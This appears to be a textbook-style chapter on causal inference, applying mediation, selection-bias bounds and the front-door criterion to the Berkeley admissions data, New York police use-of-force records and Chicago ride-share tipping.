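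James Robins and Sander Greenland pointed out in 1992 that learning the natural direct effect by experiment would require observing the same people under both conditions, and that randomising two separate groups is no substitute. By contrast, an experiment can estimate controlled direct effects by randomising both the cause and the mediator. Pearl reports the difficulty fairly and grants that standard experiments generally can't estimate natural effects. But in a model without loops whose background terms are independent, the cross-world condition holds automatically. People willing to assert such a model therefore don't have to assume the condition separately, but those who accept only what some experiment could in principle refute have reason to object to the model.

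Pearl's other reply is that courts ask this same question. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), an American appeals court said that a judge deciding whether a firm discriminated must ask, above all, if it would have treated the worker the same way had only the worker's race, age or sex been different. Pearl calls the definition of the natural direct effect a literal translation of that test. *Fair Enough* (2023) cites the ruling alongside a similarly worded 2006 European Union directive, under which direct discrimination includes treating someone worse on grounds of sex than another person "would be treated in a comparable situation".

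This is a good reason to define the quantity, but not to think that the data can be used to estimate it, because a court's need for an answer doesn't make the assumption true. The legal test helps to choose between the two direct effects. A woman who complains of her rejection wants to know what would have happened to her application, in the department she chose, if she had been a man, so the effect should be calculated with women's weights. Under the mediation formula's assumptions, the committees would have admitted 555 of the 1,835 women if they had treated them as they treated men. They actually admitted 557.

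The cross-world problem is also smaller if the question is only about committees. In Pearl's later description of the experiment, women keep their choice of department and change only the sex on the form. A university could do this with real files by altering names at random after applications arrive, though the 1973 records contain no such experiment. Because applicants would already have chosen their departments, nobody would need to know what they would have chosen had their sex been different. The experiment would measure how committees respond to a name on a form, which is narrower than the effect of sex but close to what a discrimination case is about.

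### What happened before the committees met

Bickel and colleagues concluded that the committees seemed "quite fair on the whole", and the evidence is decent if, as they assumed, the men and women in each department had comparable qualifications. It covers five years and all the departments that could be compared, not just six. It doesn't show that every committee was fair, because pooled figures can hide a department that favours men behind one that favours women. Over the five years, two of the 94 units they could examine admitted notably fewer women than expected, 16 fewer in one and 40 in the other, and two others admitted notably fewer men. One of the two shortfalls of women was probably due to a drive to recruit from minority groups, which brought in mostly men.

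Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell traced the overall gap to earlier stages of education, which had "shunted" women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. The admissions data support part of this explanation. Departments that required more undergraduate mathematics tended to be easier to enter (correlation 0.38). The rest is informed conjecture about schooling and careers, which a table of sex, department and decision does not cover.

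The arrow from sex to department may also represent things that departments did. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, suggests that a department might have advertised its programme in ways that put women off. If its committee then read every file impartially, the by-department comparison would show no bias, even though the department had discouraged women from applying. The university and its funders also decided how many places each field had, and a shortage of places in the subjects that women chose contributed to the gap whatever the committees did.

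A causal diagram cannot settle whether an admissions gap that arises through applicants' choice of department is unjust. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that the outcome may still be unfair because of what shaped women's choices, and that judging it requires values as well as causal knowledge. Finding out why women applied where they did would require records of the mathematics that girls took at school, how departments recruited, and women who considered a department but never applied.

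## Race and the use of force in New York police records

Unlike Berkeley, which kept a file on every applicant, police keep no file on the people they see but do not stop. Researchers studying whether officers treat people differently because of their race therefore usually have data only on the people officers chose to stop, and race may have influenced that choice.

The economist Roland Fryer's *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (2016, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019) analysed about five million pedestrian stops that New York police recorded between 2003 and 2013 under the Stop, Question and Frisk programme. Officers had to note any force they used, from laying hands on someone to striking them with a baton. In the raw figures, force was more than 50% more likely when the person was Black or Hispanic than when the person was white.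 Fryer then ran a regression with 125 control variables, including the precinct, the year and the person's behaviour as the officer described it. In effect, this compares stops of people of different races that have similar records. The odds of force were still 18% higher for Black people and 12% higher for Hispanic people than for white people.

To study shootings, Fryer used records from Houston, comparing police shootings with a random sample of arrests in which officers might lawfully have used lethal force, such as arrests for assaulting an officer or resisting arrest. With controls, Black people were 27% less likely to be shot at than people who were neither Black nor Hispanic, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. Fryer concluded that there were racial differences in lesser force but not in shootings.

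He said that these results describe people who had already come into contact with the police. He warned that a study that ignores who gets stopped can "misrepresent the total experience with police". The political scientists Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argued in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that the usual comparison gives wrong answers even about the people in the records.

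### What the records leave out

Their unit of analysis is the encounter, which begins when an officer sees a civilian. Their diagram has four variables:

Race → stop → force, race → force, stop ← suspicion → force

Suspicion stands for whatever the officer notices or feels but does not record on the form. It makes both a stop and the use of force more likely. Stop is a mediator between race and force, as department was between sex and admission at Berkeley. It is also a collider on the path race → stop ← suspicion → force. An investigator using the Berkeley data could choose whether to compare people within departments, but the police data include only people who were stopped, so any analysis of those data alone is conditioned on the mediator.

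An invented example shows how serious this problem can be. Officers encounter 1,000 minority civilians and 1,000 white civilians, and 100 encounters in each group are serious. They stop every minority civilian, but stop white civilians only in serious encounters. After a stop, they use force in 20% of serious cases and 2% of minor ones, regardless of race.

| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
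|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded stops | 100 | 1,000 |
| Force in serious stops | 20 | 20 |
| Force in minor stops | 0 | 18 |
| Share of recorded stops with force | 20% | 3.8% |

Race caused 18 extra uses of force, all against minority civilians, in encounters where a white person would not have been stopped. An analyst with only the recorded stops would wrongly conclude that officers are 16.2 percentage points more likely to use force against white people.

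Fryer had argued, in a later article that Knox and colleagues quote, that regression recovers the effect of race if race is as good as randomly assigned after controlling for other variables. In the example, race meets that condition among the 2,000 people officers saw, since each group has 100 serious encounters, but the comparison still gives the wrong direction for the effect. Race and seriousness are related among the people officers stopped, where every white person was in a serious encounter, compared with one in ten minority people.

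### Four kinds of encounter

Knox and colleagues group encounters by what the officer would have done with a civilian of each race. They call these groups principal strata, the statistical term for groups defined by how a unit would respond to each value of the treatment.

| | Would stop a white civilian | Would not stop a white civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop a minority civilian | Always-stop, such as an assault in progress | Anti-minority stop, such as jaywalking |
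| Would not stop a minority civilian | Anti-white stop | Never-stop, where nothing looks unusual |

The records don't show which group an encounter belongs to, because each encounter involves one civilian and we can't observe how the officer would have treated a civilian of another race. Recorded stops of minority civilians are either always-stop or anti-minority encounters, while recorded stops of white civilians are either always-stop or anti-white encounters. In the example, each race has 100 always-stop and 900 anti-minority encounters, so the records include all 1,000 encounters with minority civilians but only the 100 always-stop encounters with white civilians.

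With the groups defined, researchers can specify the estimand, the exact quantity a figure is meant to measure. Knox and colleagues complain that most researchers who study police bias never do this, and the possible estimands can differ a lot.

| Estimand | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect over all encounters | Force if the civilian were from a minority, against force if the civilian were white, with stops changing accordingly | +1.8 points |
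| Effect among recorded stops | The same, only for encounters in the records | +1.6 points |
| Effect among recorded minority stops | The same, only for minority civilians in the records | +1.8 points |
| Direct effect among recorded stops | Force against a minority civilian and a white one if the officer had to stop both | 0 |
| No estimand: the raw difference in the records | Force in minority stops minus force in white stops | −16.2 points |

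The direct effect here is a controlled direct effect, as in the Berkeley case, with the stop held fixed. It is zero because officers in the example treat everyone alike after stopping them. Knox and colleagues consider it of little use in policing, since it depends on how an officer would behave towards a white jaywalker he had been made to stop against his will. They concentrate on the effects among recorded stops, which allow for the possibility that a white jaywalker would not have been stopped, in which case no force would follow.

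### What one has to assume

Working out any of these effects from the records requires assumptions. Knox and colleagues list four they are willing to defend and two they think earlier studies relied on without saying so.

| Assumption | What it means here | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mandatory reporting | Officers use no force without a recorded stop | Officers leave minor force off the form |
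| 2. Monotonicity | No officer stops a white civilian where a minority civilian would have passed | A white person in a mostly Black district looks like a drug buyer |
| 3. Relative non-severity | For civilians of the same race, force is at least as likely in always-stop encounters as in anti-minority ones | People stopped for no good reason argue or run |
| 4. Treatment ignorability | Given the recorded circumstances, encounters with minority and white civilians are alike | Police patrol minority districts more heavily armed, and the analyst doesn't adjust for district |
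| 5. Mediator ignorability | Force is equally likely in always-stop and anti-minority encounters that look alike on paper | Suspicion affects both the stop and the force |
| 6. No racial stops | Race never affects whether officers stop someone | Officers discriminate in whom they stop |

The usual comparison gives the effect among recorded stops only under assumption 6, and the direct effect only under assumption 5. Knox and colleagues rightly object that it is strange to study police discrimination by assuming there is none in stops. If instead assumptions 1 to 4 hold and police make any anti-minority stops, the usual comparison understates the effect of race on force, except in a city where police never use force against white people.

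Assumption 4, that nothing unrecorded differs between encounters with people of different races, deserves as much suspicion as the assumptions Knox and colleagues reject. Nobody can test it, even indirectly, without data on the people whom officers left alone. Knox and colleagues don't claim that it is true. They use it to show that the selection problem would remain even without unmeasured confounders, but their corrected figures depend on it. Assumption 2 seems more plausible, since they got similar results after dropping every stop on suspicion of a drug deal.

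### Bounds in place of an estimate

What remains unknown is the share of recorded minority stops that officers would not have made had the civilian been white. Knox and colleagues call it ρ. Write F₁ for the share of minority stops with force and F₀ for the share of white stops with force. Then:

Effect among recorded minority stops = F₁ − (1 − ρ) · F₀

If the minority civilian in each of these stops were white, the officer would make no stop in a fraction ρ of them, and so, by assumption 1, would use no force. The rest are always-stop encounters, in which, by assumptions 2 and 4, force would be as frequent as in the recorded stops of white civilians. In the example ρ is 0.9, which gives 3.8 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.8 points, which is correct.

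If ρ is unknown, the formula gives a range, from the raw difference of −16.2 points when ρ is zero to nearly +3.8 as ρ approaches one. The records are consistent with any value of ρ below one, so they cannot show on their own whether the effect is positive or negative. Knox and colleagues therefore plot the result for every value of ρ and use other research to decide which values are credible.

The effect among all recorded stops stays uncertain even when ρ is known, because it includes the white stops. To work out what would have happened to those 100 white people had they been from a minority, we need to know how often officers use force against minority civilians in serious encounters, and the records mix those stops with the minor ones. Given the overall rate of 3.8% for minority stops, officers used force in at most 38% of the 100 serious ones, which would account for all 38 uses of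 force, and by assumption 3 in at least 3.8%. The effect of race over the 1,100 recorded stops must then lie between +0.2 and +3.3 percentage points, a range that includes the true value of 1.6. Without assumption 3, the lower limit would be −0.2.

Such limits are called sharp when the same data and assumptions cannot narrow them further. They are the same kind of answer as the range for the training programme with unmeasured ambition, but they are narrow enough to be useful because the analyst has made stronger assumptions.

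### New York, 2003 to 2013

Knox and colleagues took ρ from earlier studies of New York stops. Andrew Gelman, Jeffrey Fagan and Alex Kiss had examined stops from 1998 and 1999, controlling for precinct, suspected crime and each group's previous arrests. Knox and colleagues calculated that those results imply differences in crime did not explain 32% of stops of Black civilians and 35% of stops of Hispanic civilians.

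The other study, by Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff, found that stops of white people turned up evidence of the suspected crime more often than stops of Black people in similar circumstances. This difference can give a minimum for ρ. Suppose that 6% of white stops and 4% of Black stops produce a weapon. If always-stop encounters produce weapons at the white rate whatever the civilian's race, they can make up at most two-thirds of Black stops, so at least a third of Black stops are anti-minority. For the actual data, the minimum was 34%.

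With these values, Knox and colleagues reran Fryer's own regressions and compared the results with those that assume no discrimination in stops:

| Recorded stops of Black and Hispanic civilians, 2003–2013 | Assuming no racial stops | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| People handcuffed because of race | 10,000 | 56,000 |
| Incidents in which police laid hands on someone because of race | 75,000 | 307,000 |
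| Share of all uses of force due to race | 10% | 39% |

The last two rows are the same result, since police used force against Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in these years. Among all recorded stops, the uncorrected estimate is that officers handcuffed 3.9 more Black civilians per 1,000 encounters than they would have if those civilians had been white, and 0.4 more Hispanic civilians. The corrected estimates are at least 15.5 and at least 13.0.

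In their reanalysis, Knox and colleagues also found an error unrelated to selection. When Fryer studied a given level of force, he dropped every stop in which officers had used only lesser force, rather than counting it as a stop without the greater force. For batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8% of all stops involving force. Knox and colleagues restored those stops.

They have also corrected their own article twice. *Erratum* (2020) corrects a sentence that took a number from the wrong entry in a table. The article had said that police push at least 26 more Hispanic people per 1,000 encounters against a wall because of their race, eleven times the uncorrected estimate. The correct figures are 22 and nine times. *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo 2026) reports a coding error. The article said that it set ρ to 0.32 for Black civilians in its main table, but the program had used 0.35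 for both groups. Using 0.32 changes the estimates slightly and does not change the conclusions.

The source of the ρ values is a larger worry. Knox and colleagues are reassured that the two studies agree, and they argue that the lower value is cautious because past arrests may themselves reflect discrimination. But both studies used records from the same police department, one of them from years before the period in question, and both attribute to discrimination whatever their controls fail to explain. The estimate changes linearly with ρ. If the true values of ρ were half as large, about a quarter of the force against Black and Hispanic people would have been due to race, instead of 39%. That is still well over double the uncorrected 10%, but the 39% depends on the assumed ρ and should be quoted with that assumption.

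### Counting the people whom officers left alone

Better data would remove the need for ρ. If researchers knew how many people of each race officers saw, they could multiply each group's rate of force in recorded stops by its chance of being stopped, and compare the results. In the example, this gives 3.8% × 1 = 3.8% for minority civilians and 20% × 0.1 = 2% for white civilians. Knox and colleagues suggest getting the counts from traffic cameras, which photograph every passing car, and matching the number plates to police records. The method would suit searches and tickets better than shootings, which are too rare to appear often in a sample of traffic.

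Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) show in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* that estimating the effect of race as a ratio takes less information than estimating it as a difference. The risk of force for minority civilians divided by the risk for white civilians equals the ratio in the records multiplied by a correction factor. This factor is the odds that a recorded stop involves a minority civilian, divided by the odds that any encounter does. In the example, the ratio in the records is 3.8/20 = 0.19 and the factor is 10, so the product is 1.9, which matches 38 uses of force against 20. The method requires neither monotonicity nor the assumption about severity, but it does require the racial make-up of all the people officers see, which must come from another source. Applied to the New York stops, it suggests that the uncorrected ratio may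 understate the effect of race tenfold or more.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that the effect of race among recorded stops can have the opposite sign to its effect among all encounters. Suppose officers encounter 900 white and 100 minority civilians. In 20% of encounters they would stop the civilian only if that person were from a minority, in 10% only if the person were white, and they use force in half of all stops. Being from a minority then doubles the risk of force. But the records contain 90 stops of white civilians who would not have been stopped had they been from a minority, and only 20 stops of minority civilians who would not have been stopped had they been white. Among recorded stops, therefore, being from a minority reduces force on average. This reversal can happen only if officers make some stops because the civilian is white, which is why assumption 2 matters.

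In *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) estimate the disparity in arrests without relying on older studies. They used the fact that some officers in Chicago and Seattle arrest many more people per shift than colleagues on the same assignment. If the most active officers arrest everyone whom any other officer would arrest, the people they arrest show who was at risk of arrest. Black people made up 56% of those arrested but about 49% of those at risk. Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of other people, and the rate was 0.55 percentage points higher in arrests of Black people. Correcting for selection doubles that gap to 1.1 points. The formula is the one above, but the missing number, ρ, comes from the two shares. They imply a ρ of about 0.25, and 0.55 + 0.25 × 2.3 is about 1.1.

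Goncalves and colleagues also provide the best available check on Fryer's claim about shootings, which the New York records cannot test. They find that if selection in Fryer's settings was as strong as in theirs, correcting for it shrinks the gap in shootings but doesn't reverse it. Fryer's Black arrestees faced 0.73 times the risk of being shot at, and Black people at risk of arrest were about 1.3 times as likely to be arrested, so by rough arithmetic the corrected ratio is close to one. The Houston data may also have a selection problem, because officers have some say over whether a scuffle becomes an arrest for resisting. If they make that charge more readily against Black people, the comparison group will include more mild cases involving Black people, and shootings of Black people will look rarer than they should. Fryer's result on shootings is best read as a failure to find a difference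 in one city's records.

### Whether later decisions can be studied on their own

The critique seemed to invalidate much research beyond policing, because courts, lenders and employers also keep records only of people who have got past some earlier decision. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, replied that a researcher can study a later decision from such records without knowing whether the earlier one was fair.

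Gaebler and colleagues' main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrested person's file and decides whether to press charges. The officer forms an impression of the suspect's race before the arrest, and the prosecutor forms one after it. The researchers want to measure the effect of the prosecutor's impression on the charging decision among people already arrested. One could do this by randomly changing the race stated in the files. The treatment is the prosecutor's impression, which comes after the arrest, so restricting the data to arrested people is no more suspect than restricting a drug trial to people who came to the clinic.

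Without an experiment, the comparison needs a condition called subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded features, the prosecutor's perception of race must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either perception. The rules for causal diagrams show why this can hold. Suppose the prosecutor sees only the stated race, the criminal history and the officer's report. Looking only at arrested people links race to what the suspect did in the street, because both affected the arrest. But the suspect's behavior in the street reaches the prosecutor only through the report, so controlling for the report blocks the path. If the analyst lacks the report, the estimate is biased.

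Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, answered by proving what subset ignorability requires when officers discriminate in stops. If race is as good as random at the start of encounters and there are no anti-white stops, the condition holds only if officers use force at exactly the same rate in stops they would make only of minority civilians as in stops they would make of anyone. In their illustration, officers would have to use force on jaywalkers as readily as on people committing assault, and in the example above, the 2% and 20% would have to be equal. If race is not as good as random, the condition fails unless the biases from selection and unmeasured confounders cancel exactly. Knox and colleagues point out that such a coincidence has probability zero, in the same sense as the exceptions to the causal hierarchy theorem.

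The proof is sound, but the probability-zero argument proves less than it seems to, since a slightly false assumption can be harmless. Suppose half of all encounters look suspicious. Officers stop white civilians in 25% of the suspicious encounters and 12.5% of the others, and minority civilians in 100% and 50%. Minority civilians are then four times as likely to be stopped at either level of suspicion, so two-thirds of the people stopped in each group look suspicious. Selection causes no bias here, and it would cause little if the ratio were nearly the same at both levels. Assumption 4 is also an exact equality, and Knox and colleagues ask readers to accept it for the sake of argument. A critic of either side should ask how far the assumption is from the truth and how much the answer would change.

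Records of police shootings and street stops probably fall far short of what researchers need to measure discrimination in the use of force. One officer decides on both the stop and the force, within minutes and for overlapping reasons, and the suspicion behind both decisions is never recorded in a form researchers can read. Gaebler and colleagues now concede much of this. In an early draft, as quoted by Knox and colleagues, they said their formal results hold "unaltered" whether there are two deciders or one. In the later version, they call it challenging to measure discrimination by a single decider and give officers' use of force as an example.

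Much of the remaining dispute is about which effect to estimate. Gaebler and colleagues want the direct effect among recorded cases, while Knox and colleagues mainly want the total effect, which includes force that would never have happened without a discriminatory stop. Suppose the example's records stated how serious each encounter was. Comparing only the serious stops would then show no difference between the races, which is the correct direct effect in those encounters. The analyst could not compare the minor stops by race, because the records contain none of white people. The analyst could truthfully report that officers don't discriminate in using force, even though 18 people had been hurt because officers discriminated in stopping them. A police chief needs the direct effect to decide whether to retrain officers in the use of force, and the total effect to decide whether to cut back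 on stops.

Gaebler and colleagues also rightly answer their critics that a total effect is always measured from some starting point. Knox and colleagues measure it from the moment an officer sees a civilian. The officer may be on that street because of who lives there, so the encounters are already a selected set. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out decisions about where to send patrols.

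### Whether race can be a cause

Everyone in the dispute assumes that it makes sense to ask what would have happened if the civilian had been of another race. The statistician Paul Holland, who coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation" in 1986, counted something as a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment. That rule excludes race, and sex in the Berkeley case, because nobody can assign them to people.

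Pearl rejects Holland's rule that something must be manipulable to be a cause. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, place him among the scholars for whom practical or ethical obstacles to changing something have no bearing on whether it is a cause. In his framework, do(x) is a change to a model, whether or not anyone could make the same change in the world. The moon causes the tides even though nobody can move it. This answers Holland's objection but leaves open what do(race) would change and what it would leave alone. The model's equations have no meaning until that is specified, which is difficult because race is tied to many other characteristics and circumstances.

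Knox and colleagues imagine replacing the person in an encounter with someone of a different race who is at the same place and time and doing the same thing, which avoids having to imagine a change in anyone's race. The treatment is then the whole "bundle of sticks", a phrase they take from the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, including skin tone, dialect and clothing. This definition is workable, but the answer depends on what the bundle includes. An officer who is rough with everyone who speaks a dialect used mostly by Black people discriminates by race if the bundle includes dialect, but not if dialect is one of the circumstances held fixed.

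Gaebler and colleagues use the other common solution, which is to treat perceived race as the cause. An experimenter can manipulate a perception, as in the altered files. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that perceiving someone's race is not a separate event from perceiving the rest of the person. They argue that a researcher who controls for criminal record or social class must either assume that seeing a person as Black brings with it no beliefs about these matters, which they find implausible, or choose to exclude those beliefs from the effect. That choice depends on a view about which differences may fairly count. They conclude that tests for discrimination need a stated theory of what race is and what fair treatment requires, not that such tests are impossible.

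The objection has merit for the New York data. Officers justify many stops by "furtive movements", and research cited by Knox and colleagues suggests that whether they act on such behaviour depends partly on the civilian's race. If an officer sees a hand in a pocket as furtive partly because the person is Black, the diagram needs an arrow from race to suspicion. Suspicion is then a mediator as well as a common cause of stops and force. Some of Fryer's 125 controls record officers' accounts of how civilians behaved, and adjusting for those would remove part of the effect he was trying to measure.

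Critics have made a related objection to structural causal models. A variable in such a model must be something one can change without also changing the others by definition. If race consists partly of social facts about names, schooling and neighbourhood, no one can change it while holding all of them fixed. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, respond with two models at different levels of detail. They borrow the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson, and also because it is red. Red is a coarser description of crimson, not a separate cause, and changing an object from red to blue always means replacing one particular shade with another. On this account, race is a coarse description of many particular features, and changing someone's race means changing those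 features.

The researcher then has to list which features count as race for the study. Others can dispute the list, and the mathematics won't settle the dispute. For police stops, the researcher would have to state, before any calculation, whether an officer who reacts to a person's dialect, or to the block where the person is standing, is reacting to race.

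## Sharing a ride and tipping the driver in Chicago

In 2019, Uber and Lyft passengers in Chicago could order a car to themselves or pay less and agree to share it with a stranger. Many drivers believed that sharing cost them tips, and the city's records seem to support this. Passengers tipped on 20.4% of solo rides but on only 8.7% of rides for which they had agreed to share. Agreeing to share may make people tip less, perhaps because of the detour or because each passenger expects the other to tip. Or thrifty people may choose the cheaper ride and also tip less on any ride.

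Nobody measured thrift, so a researcher can't adjust for it. Researchers who studied New York's police stops had the same problem with the officer's suspicion, which nobody recorded, so they got a range of answers. Unlike the police records, the Chicago records include a step between the choice and the outcome, because they show whether a passenger who agreed to share actually did. In 30% of cases the app found nobody suitable and the passenger rode alone. Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, used that step to estimate the effect with the front-door criterion, which Pearl published in 1995.

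### The front-door diagram

Let X be 1 for a passenger who agrees to share, M be 1 if the app then matches her with another passenger, and Y be 1 if she tips. U is thrift. The diagram is:

X → M → Y, X ← U → Y

The back-door path from X through U to Y stays open because nobody can hold U fixed. The front-door criterion gives three conditions under which the mediator M makes up for this:

- M lies on every directed path from X to Y. Agreeing to share affects the tip only if the app finds a match.
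- No back-door path from X to M is open. Thrift affects who agrees to share, but not who gets a match after agreeing.
- X blocks every back-door path from M to Y. Among passengers who made the same choice, nothing unmeasured affects both the match and the tip.

Under these conditions, a researcher can estimate the effect of X on M without adjustment, and the effect of M on Y by adjusting for X. If the relationships are linear, the effect of X on Y is the product of these two effects. The general formula doesn't require linearity and follows from do-calculus.

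### The three rules of do-calculus

The aim of do-calculus is to turn an expression that contains do(x) into one that contains only quantities from the observed data. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) describes its three rules as inserting or deleting an observation, exchanging an action for an observation, and inserting or deleting an action. To test whether a rule applies, one deletes certain arrows from the diagram and checks whether any path still connects two sets of variables. Below, X, Y, Z and W are any separate sets of variables, and X or W may be empty.

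Rule 1 (observations). Seeing Z adds nothing to what we know about Y:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

This holds if X and W block every path between Z and Y after we delete the arrows into X.

Rule 2 (exchange). Setting Z to a value and seeing it at that value tell us the same about Y:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

This holds if X and W block every path between Z and Y after we delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.

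Rule 3 (actions). Setting Z makes no difference to Y:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

This holds if X and W block every path between Z and Y after we delete the arrows into X and into each member of Z that doesn't affect anything in W.

All three tests delete the arrows into X because do(x) has already replaced whatever normally determines X. The exchange rule also deletes the arrows out of Z, which removes the effects of Z and leaves only its back-door paths. If those are all blocked, any association between Z and Y must be an effect of Z, so observing Z and setting it give the same prediction for Y. The rule for actions instead deletes the arrows into Z, which leaves only the effects of Z. If none of them reaches Y, setting Z does not change Y.

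The exception in that last rule covers observations that Z influences. When Z takes its natural value, an observed effect of Z gives information about Z's causes, which may also cause Y. The effect no longer gives that information when somebody sets Z by hand. The test keeps the arrows into Z so that it includes this path.

### Deriving the front-door formula

The target is P(y | do(x)), the share of passengers who would tip if all of them agreed to share (x = 1) or if none did (x = 0).

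1. P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(y | do(x), m) · P(m | do(x))

   This is ordinary probability, splitting passengers by whether they get a match.

2. P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x)

Rule 2 applies because deleting the arrow out of X leaves only one path between X and M, X ← U → Y ← M, and the collider Y blocks it.

3. P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m))

   Rule 2. Delete the arrow into X and the arrow out of M. No path between M and Y remains.

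4. P(y | do(x), do(m)) = P(y | do(m))

   Rule 3. Delete the arrows into X and into M, which leaves X connected to nothing.

5. P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | do(m), x′) · P(x′ | do(m))

This again uses ordinary probability to split passengers by the choice they made. Here x′ runs over both choices, and x is the choice we impose.

6. P(x′ | do(m)) = P(x′)

Rule 3 applies because, once the arrow into M is deleted, the only path from M to X passes through the collider Y, which blocks it. This means that forcing a match (M) on people can't change the choice (X) they have already made.

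7. P(y | do(m), x′) = P(y | m, x′)

Rule 2 applies because, once the arrow out of M is deleted, the only remaining path from M to Y is M ← X ← U → Y, and the observed x′ blocks it.

Putting these together gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) · P(x′)

The formula no longer contains U. The inner sum gives the effect of M by back-door adjustment, controlling for X, and the outer sum weights the result by how often each choice leads to a match.

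### When no sequence of rules works

Someone who tries the rules on a harder diagram and gets nowhere might just have missed a step. Two pairs of researchers proved in 2006 that if an effect is identified, some sequence of the rules will turn it into an expression with no do() in it. Huang and Valtorta's procedure, in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, uses only the rules for exchange and for actions, as the derivation above does. Shpitser and Pearl, in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, describe their own proof and extend the result to effects among people with given observed characteristics, such as patients with a certain test result.

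This property is called completeness. It is useful in practice because if no sequence of rules removes do(), the effect is not identified, and no other analysis of the same data can help. Researchers don't have to search for such a sequence by hand, because Shpitser and Pearl give an algorithm that returns either a formula for the effect or a part of the diagram, called a hedge, that proves the effect isn't identified.

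The smallest hedge is X → Y with a hidden common cause. Let the hidden cause be a fair coin, and let X always copy it. In one model, Y is 1 when X and the coin differ and 0 otherwise, while in the other, Y is always 0. Since X never differs from the coin, Y is always 0 in the data from both models. But if someone sets X to 1 regardless of the coin, Y is 1 half the time in the first model and never in the second. Shpitser and Pearl's proof uses coins to build similar pairs of models for every hedge.

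If agreeing to share affected tips in any way other than through a match, the Chicago diagram would need an arrow from X (agreeing to share) to Y (tipping). It would then contain this hedge, and the effect could not be identified, even with data on a hundred million rides.

Pearl says that the completeness results close "the chapter of nonparametric identification of causal effects". "Nonparametric" is an important limit, because the proofs concern what follows from a diagram alone, without assumptions about the form of the functions. A researcher may be willing to assume more, for example that the effects are linear, or that no officer stops a white civilian where he would have let a minority civilian pass. Such assumptions can identify an effect, or at least narrow the range of its possible values, when do-calculus can't.

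### 95.7 million rides

Chicago publishes a record of every Uber and Lyft ride, with the fare rounded to the nearest $2.50 and the tip to the nearest dollar. Bellemare and colleagues used 95.7 million rides from 2019:

| Passenger's choice and result | Rides (millions) | Average charge | Share who tipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo ride | 77.0 | $13.39 | 20.4% |
| Agreed to share, matched | 13.1 | $9.83 | 8.6% |
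| Agreed to share, not matched | 5.6 | $9.36 | 9.2% |

The lower two rows suggest that sharing the ride explains little of the gap in tipping. People who agreed to share but rode alone tipped almost as rarely as people who did share, and far less often than people who ordered a solo ride. Being matched lowered the tipping rate by about 0.6 percentage points, and 70% of those who agreed to share were matched. By this crude calculation, agreeing to share lowered the rate by 0.4 points, compared with a raw gap of 11.7 points.

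Matches aren't random across the whole city, however. A match is more likely when a baseball game has just ended and thousands of people want cars at once, and tipping may also differ at such times. Bellemare and colleagues therefore compared rides between the same two of Chicago's 77 districts in the same two-hour slot of the same day. They also controlled for the fare. With these controls, passengers who agreed to share were 6.3 points less likely to tip. This is the naive estimate, since it takes no account of thrift. The front-door estimate multiplies two regression coefficients:

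0.677 × (−0.0115) = −0.0078

Agreeing to share a ride raised the chance of actually sharing one by 67.7 percentage points, and sharing lowered the chance of a tip by 1.15 points. The product of these two effects is the effect of agreeing to share, which lowered the chance of a tip by about 0.8 points. The naive estimate of the driver's loss is 14 cents a ride, and the front-door estimate is less than one cent.

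In the text of their article, Bellemare and colleagues report a naive effect of 6.8 percent and a front-door effect of 0.84 percent. These are elasticities, calculated by multiplying each coefficient by the share of passengers who agreed to share and dividing by the overall tipping rate. They are easy to misread as the percentage fall in one passenger's chance of tipping. A fall of 6.3 percentage points from the solo rate of 20.4 percent would reduce that chance by nearly a third, so the coefficients are safer to use.

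Sampling error is negligible with this many rides, so the remaining doubt is whether the diagram is correct. The naive estimate of 6.3 points is the sum of the front-door estimate, 0.8, and the coefficient on X when the regression also includes M, 5.5. Linear regression guarantees this sum whatever caused the gap. Under the front-door diagram, the 5.5 points are due to thrift and any other differences between people who choose to share and those who don't. If agreeing to share also affected tips directly, the 5.5 points would include that effect too, and the regression would not reveal it.

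### Whom the result covers

The front-door formula averages over both choices, so it requires the tipping rate of people who ordered a solo ride and then shared one. No one did this, because the app never puts a stranger in the car with someone who didn't agree to share. An empty group would also make the adjustment formula unusable if a district put every resident through the training course.

A narrower question does have an answer. What would the people who agreed to share have done if they hadn't agreed? They would have ridden alone. By the first front-door condition they would then have tipped as they do when they agree to share and ride alone anyway, and by the third, the unmatched passengers are a fair sample of them. So:

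Effect on those who agreed = E(Y | X = 1) − E(Y | X = 1, M = 0)

The method excludes solo passengers, who make up four-fifths of the data. It uses people who agreed to share but got no match to represent everyone who agreed, and the result applies only to those who agreed. The result does not show how a business traveller who always rides alone would tip after a detour with a stranger.

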